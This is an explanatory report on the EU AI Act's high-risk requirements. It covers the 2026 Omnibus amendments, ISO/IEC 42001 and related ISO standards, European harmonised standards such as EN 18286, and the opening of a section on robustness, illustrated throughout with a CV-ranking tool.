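Many of these duties depend on words that the Act does not define precisely. Accuracy must be "appropriate" and data "sufficiently representative". The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which leaves "reasonably foreseeable" undefined. A vendor can easily foresee that a recruiter might reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications. It is harder to foresee that an employer might use the tool to choose which existing staff to dismiss, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the vendor should have planned for it.

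Article 9 also requires the vendor to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". Because this wording doesn't mention cost, a literal reading would require every feasible improvement, however expensive. But the article covers only risks that the vendor can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't have to make a fix that is too expensive.

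There are good reasons for such wording. The same articles apply to software that ranks job applicants and software that prioritises emergency calls, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be unacceptable in the other. Fixed figures would also go out of date. Article 8 instead ties compliance to the state of the art, so providers have to do more as methods improve. A precise threshold would also give companies a reason to stop improving their systems once they reached it.

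The main objection is that the vendor, which has money at stake, is the first to interpret all these words, as it is with acceptable risk. National authorities may also interpret them differently. Legislators acknowledged this risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026. Vague terms can also cover too much. Legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" because it was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

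Flexible wording is easier to justify for accuracy than for fairness. Vendors and employers usually both want a more accurate tool, so they have some reason to read "appropriate" strictly. They don't necessarily gain from a strict reading of the duties that protect rejected applicants. Standards and guidelines are supposed to narrow the range of possible readings, but they must be published in time. In 2026 legislators removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, partly to give companies more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

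### What the AI Omnibus changed

The amending law is known as the AI Omnibus because it changes several laws at once. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It added the two bans and cut back several duties.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, because legislators moved it to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 where the AI Act overlaps with product law that protects people at least as well. It can then limit the AI Act's duties there, provided that overall protection does not fall. This should spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, though how much it helps depends on how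 strictly the Commission judges whether two protections are equivalent.

The duty on AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly, has become much easier to meet. Companies used to have to ensure, to the best of their ability, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

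Smaller firms also got relief. Most small and medium-sized companies can now set up parts of the quality management system in a simplified way, an option once open only to the very smallest companies. They can also use a shorter form for technical documentation, as can companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. If the vendor of the ranking tool has thirty employees, these changes could save it a lot of paperwork, but the tool itself must still meet the same requirements.

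The most important change was to the timetable.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| The two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
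| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Was the delay justified?

Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Without the delay, the vendor of the ranking tool would have had to comply in August 2026 with no harmonised standard to follow and no final guidelines on whether its product was high-risk. Some of the money it spent might have been wasted once the standards appeared.

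However, vendors can comply without standards, and Article 17 requires those that do to document the other means they use. Applicants must wait sixteen months longer for protections designed for AI, although data protection and equality law still cover them. The delay does not harm the institutions that missed their deadlines or the vendors, except perhaps vendors that had prepared on time.

The delay also has a lasting effect because, apart from the bans, the Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on sale or in use before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private customers have no final deadline. According to the Omnibus, one lawful sale covers every later copy of the same model. If the vendor sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can still sell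 that version to new employers in 2029 without any assessment. Software rarely stays the same for long, so many vendors will lose this protection when they update their products. But the rule also gives them a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

The official case for delay is convincing for duties that depend on technical detail or on an authority to supervise them, but much weaker for simple duties. For example, employers don't need a European standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, so legislators could have let that duty start in August 2026.

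## What do the ISO standards ask of an organisation?

A vendor that wants to organise its AI work before December 2027 can start with ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, without waiting for the remaining European standards. It came out in December 2023, and any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can follow it. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation governs its AI work and sets no performance level for the AI itself.

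ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same clause numbers and headings as its AI management standard, so a firm that follows either one already has many of the processes it needs. According to *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024), a firm with an information security system can add AI management with minimal effort. That is probably true of document control and internal audits, but less likely for impact assessments, because a firm that has concentrated on protecting information may never have studied how its software affects people outside the firm.

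### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements follow the plan-do-check-act management cycle. A firm plans its work (clauses 4 to 7), does it (clause 8), checks the results (clause 9), corrects what went wrong (clause 10) and repeats the cycle.

Clause 4, on context, requires the firm to work out its role and what affects its AI work, from the law to competitors. It must identify the interested parties and their requirements, then decide which requirements the management system will address. A vendor of CV-sorting software would presumably list employers, regulators and job applicants. The firm also sets the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of the firm.

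Clause 5 puts top management in charge of adopting an AI policy, which must commit the firm to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also provide the resources and give someone the authority to report back on the system's performance.

Most of the difficult decisions come in clause 6, on planning. The firm sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against them and decides how to treat those that are too high. It also designs a process for assessing how its AI affects individuals and society, and sets objectives that are measurable "if practicable". Clause 7 covers support, such as competent staff, evidence of their competence, and document control, so that people can find the right version.

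Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out these plans. The firm must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and control relevant products and services from suppliers. Clause 9 requires it to measure how well the system works, run internal audits with impartial auditors, and present the results to top management.

Clause 10 deals with failures. Suppose an employer complains that the CV software garbles applications laid out in two columns. Besides repairing those applications, the firm must consider why the fault occurred (perhaps nobody had tested unusual layouts) and look for similar faults elsewhere. If it then adds such layouts to its tests, it must review whether the change worked and keep a record.

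### Controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, which range from policies and data to suppliers and customers. Most are a single sentence describing an activity. For example, control A.8.3 requires the organisation to give interested parties a way to report harm from the system. A rejected applicant could use it if the vendor tells applicants about it. Annex B gives several pages of advice on carrying out the controls, but a firm may depart from it without explaining why.

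The firm doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It first chooses how to treat each risk, and reducing the risk is only one option. The company StackAware describes its choices on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It passes some of its copyright risk to OpenAI by relying on OpenAI's promise to indemnify customers. It reduces the risk of leaking sensitive information by using a version of ChatGPT that does not train on what users type. It also accepted a small remaining risk, and it applied every control in Annex A.

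Next, the firm decides which controls it needs, adding its own if necessary, and compares them with Annex A to check for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave out a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. An employer that buys all its AI could reasonably exclude the control on documenting how a system was designed. Finally, a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

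A buyer can learn more from this statement than from the certificate, because it shows which controls the vendor decided not to use. But the standard requires the vendor to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a buyer should ask for the statement before signing a contract.

### From a risk to a record

Suppose the vendor of the CV software lists the risk that its tool may score people lower for career gaps. The vendor records the consequence (good applicants, many of them mothers, lose interviews) and the likelihood, which is high because few past hires in the tool's training data had gaps. Under the vendor's criteria, this level of risk to applicants is unacceptable, so the vendor has to act.

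The vendor chooses control A.6.2.4, which requires it to define how it will check that the tool meets its specification (verification) and works for its purpose (validation). The vendor lists the control in its statement of applicability and gives the career-gap risk as a reason for including it.

The vendor writes its own test procedure because the control does not prescribe one. Before each release, a tester takes 500 CVs that recruiters have judged to be good, copies each one with a two-year gap added, and runs both sets through the tool. The new version can go on sale only if the gap lowers the average score by less than 3 points out of 100, and a named manager must sign the result.

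The record for one version might show a 5-point drop, a decision to hold the release, a change to the model, a 2-point drop in a second test, and the manager's signature. An auditor can pick that version from the list of releases, ask for the record and compare it with the procedure. If the test is missing, or the manager signed before the tester finished, the auditor has found a nonconformity.

The auditor would have much less to say about the 3-point limit. If the vendor had set the limit at 10, the first version would have gone on sale with equally good paperwork.

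### What the firm decides for itself

Annex B gives its own example of a target that the firm sets, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, with recall, the share of suitable people who reach the shortlist:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the tool shortlists 80 people, 60 of them suitable, its precision is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.60. This gives an F1 score of about 0.67. A vendor with an F1 target of 0.60 can sell this tool, while one with a target of 0.80 must improve it first, yet both can hold the same certificate. The score also doesn't show which suitable applicants the tool overlooked, and all 40 of them could have career gaps.

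If a firm misses the target, Annex B advises it to reconsider or manage the shortcomings, which can include reconsidering the performance requirements themselves.

The firm's freedom is limited, because its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, its risk assessment must consider the consequences for individuals and societies, and repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent results. A vendor would therefore fail an honest audit if it never considered applicants, but could pass if it considered them, judged the risk to them tolerable by its own criteria and had a manager accept it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with American guidance and the AI Act, concludes that the standard leaves the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contract or, in the EU, law.

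The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is no stricter on this point. It ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's own tolerance for risk. NIST's crosswalk, a table that matches the framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, pairs this passage with the clauses on risk criteria, assessment and treatment.

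### Terms, risks and impacts

Three other standards supply much of what a firm needs to apply ISO/IEC 42001. The first, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms for data, machine learning, trustworthiness and other subjects, so that a developer and an auditor mean the same thing by "test data". It is the only outside document whose content counts as part of 42001's requirements.

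ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts the general standard ISO 31000 to AI. The firm sets the scope and the risk criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and monitors and records the results. It should consult people throughout. The guidance advises firms to talk with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation because AI can affect so many people. For some of the general principles, it adds nothing to ISO 31000.

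It does, however, warn that "risk" has different meanings in different standards. ISO 31000 and related standards define a risk as a possible deviation from the organisation's objectives, for better or worse, while safety standards usually count only possible harm. The difference can change what a firm looks for. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm starts by looking for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, so a vendor whose only objective is to fill vacancies quickly might not notice the career-gap problem at that stage.

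An impact assessment is a safeguard against this, since it starts with the people affected. ISO/IEC 42001 requires one but gives little detail. The detail is in ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which covers these steps:

1. Document the process and fit it into the organisation's other procedures.
2. Decide when to assess a system and how much the assessment should cover.
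3. Assign responsibilities.
4. Set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts.
5. Carry out the assessment and analyse the results.
6. Record and report them, and obtain approval.
7. Monitor the system and review the assessment.

The written assessment describes the system, its data and models, its intended and unintended uses, and where and in which languages it will operate. Place and language could matter a great deal for the CV software, because a tool its vendor has tested only on Irish applications may misjudge Polish qualifications. The assessors then identify who is affected, the foreseeable benefits and harms, including those from failure and misuse, and what the organisation will do about them. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), a summary from Britain's standards body, BSI, the standard also contains a classification of harms and benefits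 and a template.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that organisations can obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for 23894 or 42005, which only give guidance. An auditor can therefore insist on an impact assessment but can't fault it just for ignoring the advice in 42005. This means a vendor can disregard 42005, the document that deals most directly with applicants' interests, and still be certified.

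### What else SC 42 is writing

SC 42, the committee behind these standards, works on much more than management. The main documents in Portail Qualité's July 2026 catalogue, together with 23894 and 42005, fall into seven groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Examples published | Examples in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Describing AI | 22989 (terms), 23053 (machine-learning systems) | 25059 (quality models) |
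| Running an organisation | 42001, 23894, 42005 | 42105 (human oversight), TS 25568 (risks of generative AI) |
| Managing data | 8183 (data life cycle), 5259 series (data quality) | 25590 (output of generative AI) |
| Testing a system | 24029 series (robustness), TS 12791 (bias) | 42119 series (testing), 4213 (performance), 23282 (language systems) |
| Explaining and recording | 12792 (transparency), TS 6254 (explainability) | 24970 (logging), 25870 (incident reports) |
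| Considering society | TR 20226 (environment) | 22443 (ethical concerns), 25029 (nudging) |
| Auditing and certifying | 42006 (certification bodies) | 42007 (assessment schemes) |

The committee finished the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, well before much of the technical material that would help a firm apply it. For example, 42001 has controls on testing and logging, but the general series on testing AI and the standard on logging were still drafts in July. Some of the drafts revise older documents, including 4213 and 25059, and 42001 cites earlier versions of those two. A firm that seeks certification now will have to design more of its own tests than one that waits a few years.

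### Is a good process enough?

The main argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it applies to many sectors. Its annex on sectors names health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy, and no single accuracy figure could suit them all. Outside auditors can certify a firm against it, but not against the NIST framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also used across borders. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text word for word as an Indian standard. CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026, and its members, including the British and Turkish standards bodies, had until September to adopt it nationally. This approval did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. In the United States, Colorado's original AI law let companies rely on ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework as part of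 a legal defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Critics of management standards object that a firm can follow every procedure and still sell a bad product, as the career-gap test shows. One reply is that the AI Act doesn't give figures either, for similar reasons. But a market surveillance authority or a court can eventually tell a vendor that its reading of "appropriate" accuracy was wrong. An auditor of a management system can't replace a lawful but lenient target with a stricter one.

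A better defence is that the standard makes the firm commit itself in writing. Once the vendor has written down its limit of 3 points, people can object that the limit is too generous or that a manager ignored it. This probably helps most inside the firm, where an engineer who wants to delay a release can now point to a document. It helps outsiders much less, because the standard lets the firm decide how much of this documentation they may see.

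Buyers can combine the certificate with separate evidence about the product. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) proposes doing this when choosing language models for software engineering. Its method uses ISO/IEC 42001 to judge the provider's maturity, and NIST's framework for indicators of the model's robustness and security.

Outsiders also have to pay to read most of the rules. IEC's online shop charges 155 Swiss francs for the 26 pages of ISO/IEC 23894 (2023). The vocabulary is an exception, since AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* (2022) lists it as free to access. These prices matter less to a company about to pay for an audit than to an applicant, a journalist or a small charity that wants to know what a vendor's certificate means. The cost can add up, because 27 of the 29 documents in the bibliography of ISO/IEC 42001 are other ISO or IEC publications.

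Many of the organisations in McKinsey's survey named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, but how they use it is less clear. Dhiman, drawing mostly on practitioners' analyses, describes companies in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, engineers adopt the NIST framework and lawyers read the AI Act on their own. Each group then keeps its own lists of AI systems and risks. He proposes a single register that links each control and piece of evidence to all three texts. The idea is plausible, and a small vendor would save work by running its career-gap test once and filing the result under all three. But he has not tried it in the field, and the trial he suggests would measure how much duplication of controls and evidence falls and the rate at which gaps are detected, not harm to the people the systems affect.

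Dhiman also warns against treating the three texts as interchangeable, as many crosswalks do. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, the NIST framework organises the work of managing risk, and the AI Act regulates particular systems according to their intended purpose. A bank may find from its own measurements that its credit-scoring software poses little risk, but the software is still high-risk under EU law. He therefore advises recording both results and never substituting the first for the second. An ISO auditor can also use a test report to check that the vendor followed its own procedure, while a European authority can use the same report to help judge whether the software meets the Act.

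## Does following a standard prove compliance with the law?

Following a standard never proves that an AI system complies with the AI Act, but it can shift the burden of proof. If the vendor of the CV software follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the software meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

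### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. It replaced the request two years later because legislators had settled the final text and the draft standards were late. The new request, which CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers the same ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

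The request also says that the drafters' definitions must not contradict the Act's and that, where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The drafters must use "accuracy" to mean the system's ability to perform its task, of which statistical accuracy is only one possible measure. The CV software, for example, can closely match an employer's past decisions without finding suitable people.

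JTC 21's working groups write the draft, which then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and submit them along with a vote on the draft. The enquiry for EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

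The committee revises the text after the enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue of iTeh, an online seller of standards. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

Every standard written for the Act must include an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act's articles. The annex must also name any relevant requirement that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. A clause that only refers to another standard can't be counted as covering the relevant requirement. Vendors may find the annex the most useful part of the document, because it shows the limits of the legal protection the standard gives.

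The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and its own request. If the assessment is positive, it adopts a decision publishing the standard's reference (its number and title, not its text) in the Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, but it can also decline to publish. Decision 768/2008/EC, the EU's general template for product laws (reproduced in *Vendimi EC 768*, 2025), allows member states or the Commission to object to a standard that does not entirely satisfy the law.

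Publication by CEN and CENELEC is therefore not enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard on 30 July and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, which was correct in the sense that CEN and CENELEC had written it at the Commission's request. But a vendor who followed it in August got no presumption of conformity, because the Commission did not list it until 14 October.

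### What the presumption does

If the vendor follows a listed standard on logging and an inspector thinks its logs record too little, the inspector has to show that they don't satisfy Article 12, whereas without the standard the vendor would have to explain why they do. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority with few technical staff will therefore probably look first at companies that followed no standard.

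The inspector can still overturn the presumption with evidence. If tests show that the tool's logs do not let anyone trace why it ranked an applicant last, the vendor can't defend the tool simply by citing the standard.

The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and it applies only under the AI Act. A woman whom the software rejected because of her sex can still sue under equality law, and the court has no reason to presume anything in the vendor's favour. A standard for providers also doesn't help the employer show that its recruiters supervised the tool properly.

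Finally, the vendor may comply without following the standard. In theory this should be realistic, because under Decision 768/2008/EC, essential requirements should be precise enough to create binding obligations by themselves, and those for toys often are. But it is hard to tell from the Act alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and a small vendor that departs from the standard has to pay to develop its own justification and then persuade an authority to accept it. Many small firms may therefore feel that they have to follow harmonised standards, even though the law makes this voluntary.

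This legal weight also makes standards harder to keep behind a paywall. The campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought a case against the Commission, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. In its 2025 request, the Commission accepts that people may ask for the AI standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. That right concerns finished standards, but the one on risk management is still a draft, for which Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), charges at least €173.40.

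### EN 18286, the first listed standard

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission listed EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing five days later. The standard applies to providers in every sector and mainly supports compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

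In ISO 9001, "quality" includes what customers expect. In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), it instead means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. Under this definition, the CV software has poor quality if it breaks the Act, even if an employer is very satisfied with it.

The published standard has different clause numbers from the draft and may differ in detail, but the draft shows how the system works. The vendor first lists the legal requirements that apply to each of its AI systems. For each requirement, it then chooses to use a listed harmonised standard, common specifications adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own solution. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it must justify the choice and keep objective evidence that the AI system meets the requirement.

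Next, the vendor turns the legal requirements into specifications for the tool. These must be complete, unambiguous and checkable. Test procedures must be reproducible and include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting a result. The vendor's career-gap test, with its limit of 3 points, would fit this well. The vendor also has to check its suppliers, keep technical documentation for each system, and write instructions that employers can understand.

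The vendor's duties continue after the sale. It must monitor how the tool performs for as long as anyone uses it, review changes to it, and report serious incidents. If the tool doesn't conform, the vendor must tell the relevant authorities, distributors and employers what it has done in response.

An example in the draft calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" when developing AI to recruit or manage staff. But the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consulting people about their rights. In a standard, "should" marks advice, so a vendor could skip the consultation and still conform to the draft. It would have been better to require consultation, at least for systems that affect people who never chose to use them.

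It is also unclear whether listing EN 18286 would create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The 2025 request describes the presumption under Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17, although it also asks for a standard on Article 17. Smith wrote during the enquiry that EN 18286 would "hopefully" confer a presumption for that article. The European Parliament describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". Either way, an authority would find it hard to fault a vendor's quality management system for following a standard that the Commission had assessed and listed, so the uncertainty would matter mainly if a dispute reached a court.

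A larger limitation is that EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its compliance, not the properties of its product. A provider that follows it perfectly gets no presumption that its data are representative or that its product's accuracy is appropriate. That presumption would have to come from other standards, none of which the Commission has listed.

### Is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate enough?

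A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough to prove compliance with the law, because the Commission has not listed that standard. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard for Article 9 (prEN 18228), makes clearer how ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the European standards.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | The organisation, or a part that it chooses | The provider's organisation, with duties for each AI system | Each AI system |
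| Whose risks count | The organisation's, with an assessment of effects on people | Those of the people affected | Those of the people affected |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | A manager, using the firm's own criteria | The provider, through its risk management system | The provider, using objective criteria that it sets |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption | Listed in October 2026 | None until the Commission lists it |

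The risk draft, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property or the environment only where this can affect people in one of those ways, and it excludes risks to organisations themselves. If the vendor buys insurance against discrimination claims, it can treat this under ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of dealing with one of its own risks. Under prEN 18228, the insurance would not reduce the risk to applicants, because the tool would still reject the same people.

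The draft borrows heavily from product safety, including some terms from the standard on risk management for medical devices. The vendor identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates the risk from the probability and severity of that harm. It then reduces the risk, choosing measures in a set order of preference, and checks that they work. Finally, it evaluates the risk that remains from each hazard and the overall risk from all of them. Evaluating the overall risk could catch a tool with several small flaws, each tolerable alone, that all disadvantage the same people.

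Severity is harder to judge for rights than for injuries. JTC 21's 2025 working definition of severity, quoted in the EN 18286 draft, includes how many people a harm affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it affects children or others disproportionately at risk. If a hiring tool scores a million applications a year, deducting 2 points for a career gap may deny thousands of people an interview, and most of them will never find out. The deduction may still look trivial in any single case.

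Both ISO/IEC 42001 and prEN 18228 let a firm accept some remaining risk, which is unavoidable because any tool may misjudge someone. The European draft sets tighter conditions, requiring the provider to use objective criteria and take account of the state of the art, meaning what experts generally accept as good practice. For example, a provider couldn't reasonably accept a 10-point penalty for career gaps if competitors had routinely cut theirs to 2.

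But the draft's scope also states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The vendor still chooses between 3 points and 10. If the Commission lists the standard in this form, a vendor who chose by the right procedure will be presumed to have met Article 9. An authority could challenge the figure by showing that the criteria were not objective or that the vendor ignored better methods, but it could not show that the figure exceeded a limit in the standard, because there is none. Companies that expect the European standards to set a limit on bias will probably be disappointed by this one.

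### What carries over from ISO/IEC 42001

A vendor that already has the ISO certificate can reuse work it did for that certificate. The draft of EN 18286 identifies its clauses on top management, policy and objectives as modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex shows how the two documents correspond. The vendor can keep its document controls, its records of staff competence, much of its supplier checking and its regular reviews. Its test records, including the signed results of the career-gap test, are also useful.

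Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor could set its own objectives for its management system and justify leaving out controls it considered unnecessary. Smith notes that a standard for the Act may not let providers pick from a list of controls in this way. The vendor therefore has to work from the Act's requirements instead and account for every one that applies. If it certified only its head office, it must also extend the management system to the teams that build and maintain the high-risk tool.

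The vendor also has to add technical documentation in the form the Act requires, a plan for monitoring each system after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents, answering authorities and recalling a product. A general management standard leaves these largely open. Most of this work is on the product rather than the firm, so the vendor's engineers will have to do much of it.

Some other ISO work may fit the Act more easily. CEN and CENELEC planned to put ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging, to a European ballot as well. The draft of EN 18286 refers to it for record-keeping. Logging raises fewer disputes about values than risk does, which may explain why one text can serve as both an international and a European standard.

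### The standards still to come

JTC 21's remaining drafts for the Act are at different stages. *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* both went to enquiry in May 2026, according to iTeh's records. "In development" in the table is the European Parliament's description from October 2026, which covers any stage before publication.

| Draft | Subject | Article served | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In enquiry from May 2026; German enquiry closed on 11 November |
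| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Accuracy and the rest of the "trustworthiness framework" | 13 to 15 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
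| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The table has no separate draft for Article 11, which covers technical documentation. The Commission did not ask for one and instead told CEN and CENELEC to cover the subject in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

The drafts depend on one another. The risk standard, for instance, includes prEN 18229-1 in its requirements, so a vendor can't fully apply the risk standard until JTC 21 has finished both. The committee is preparing a guide to how the standards fit together, which StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, but a small vendor may well want to read it first.

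### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission in September 2024 of significant delays, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The new request of 23 June 2025 gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks, and they missed that deadline too. The second deadline seems unrealistic, since at that point not even EN 18286, which turned out to be the quickest of the standards, had gone to public enquiry.

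The Commission described the subject as technically complex and novel. The timing also made the work harder, because the drafters spent their first year working from a proposal that legislators were still changing. They also had to turn duties about fundamental rights into clauses that an engineer could test, with few earlier product standards to copy.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on in October 2025. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the results for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. In that case JTC 21 would deal with the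 enquiry comments after publication, in the next version of the standard.

This last measure saves time, but it allows a standard to be published with known flaws. Suppose that most national bodies approve the bias standard, but equality bodies point out in the enquiry that its tests overlook people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without fixing the gap, and the Commission could list it. The main remaining safeguard would be the Commission's assessment, since the Commission can refuse the text. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and stressed that the enquiry itself stays open to everyone. That is a fair defence of the smaller drafting group but a weaker defence of postponing the comments, because an open enquiry is much less useful if nobody has to act on the answers before publication.

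The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, but almost certainly not all of them will be. EN 18286, which went through a formal vote, was listed almost nine months after its enquiry closed. The enquiry on the risk standard closed on 14 July in Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI risk management* (2026), and on 11 November in Germany. At the same pace, the Commission would list the risk standard between April and August 2027. The listing could come earlier if the vote is skipped, or later if the assessment is difficult.

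The vendor of the CV software, whose duties begin on 2 December 2027, would then have four to eight months to adapt to the risk standard. That is tight but possible for a firm that has followed the drafts. The standards that have not yet reached enquiry are more worrying. The Commission may also have to extend its request, which expires on 28 February 2027.

### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules of its own that carry the same presumption as a listed standard. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, deliver something that does not match it, or fail to deal adequately with fundamental rights. A further condition is that no listed standard covers the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable period.

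Common specifications put more pressure on providers than standards do, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission lists a harmonised standard, it must repeal any common specifications that cover the same requirements.

The missed deadlines satisfied one of these conditions in 2025, but EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties instead. There was a good argument for leaving the drafting to JTC 21, because the Commission would have had to answer the same technical questions with fewer specialists and less time for consultation, then withdraw its specifications when the standards arrived. That argument gets weaker as December 2027 approaches. If the drafts on bias and datasets are still unfinished by mid-2027, even rough common specifications would probably serve vendors and applicants better than having each company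 invent its own.

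## How is robustness defined and tested?

A robust AI system keeps working when conditions change. The CV software, for example, should give an applicant the same score whether she sends a PDF or a Word file. To test this, somebody has to decide which changes to test, how much worse the software may perform under them, and how many tests are enough. Article 15 of the AI Act specifies none of these, and the European standard on robustness is at an early stage.

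### What Article 15 requires

Besides an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which the provider can achieve partly through backups or a fail-safe plan. Finally, it must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Article 15 names five threats of this last kind, and all of them could affect the CV software:

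- Data poisoning: someone plants false records in the training data, such as invented star employees who all attended one college.
- Model poisoning: someone tampers with a ready-made component that the vendor builds on.
- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an applicant designs a CV to make the tool misjudge it.
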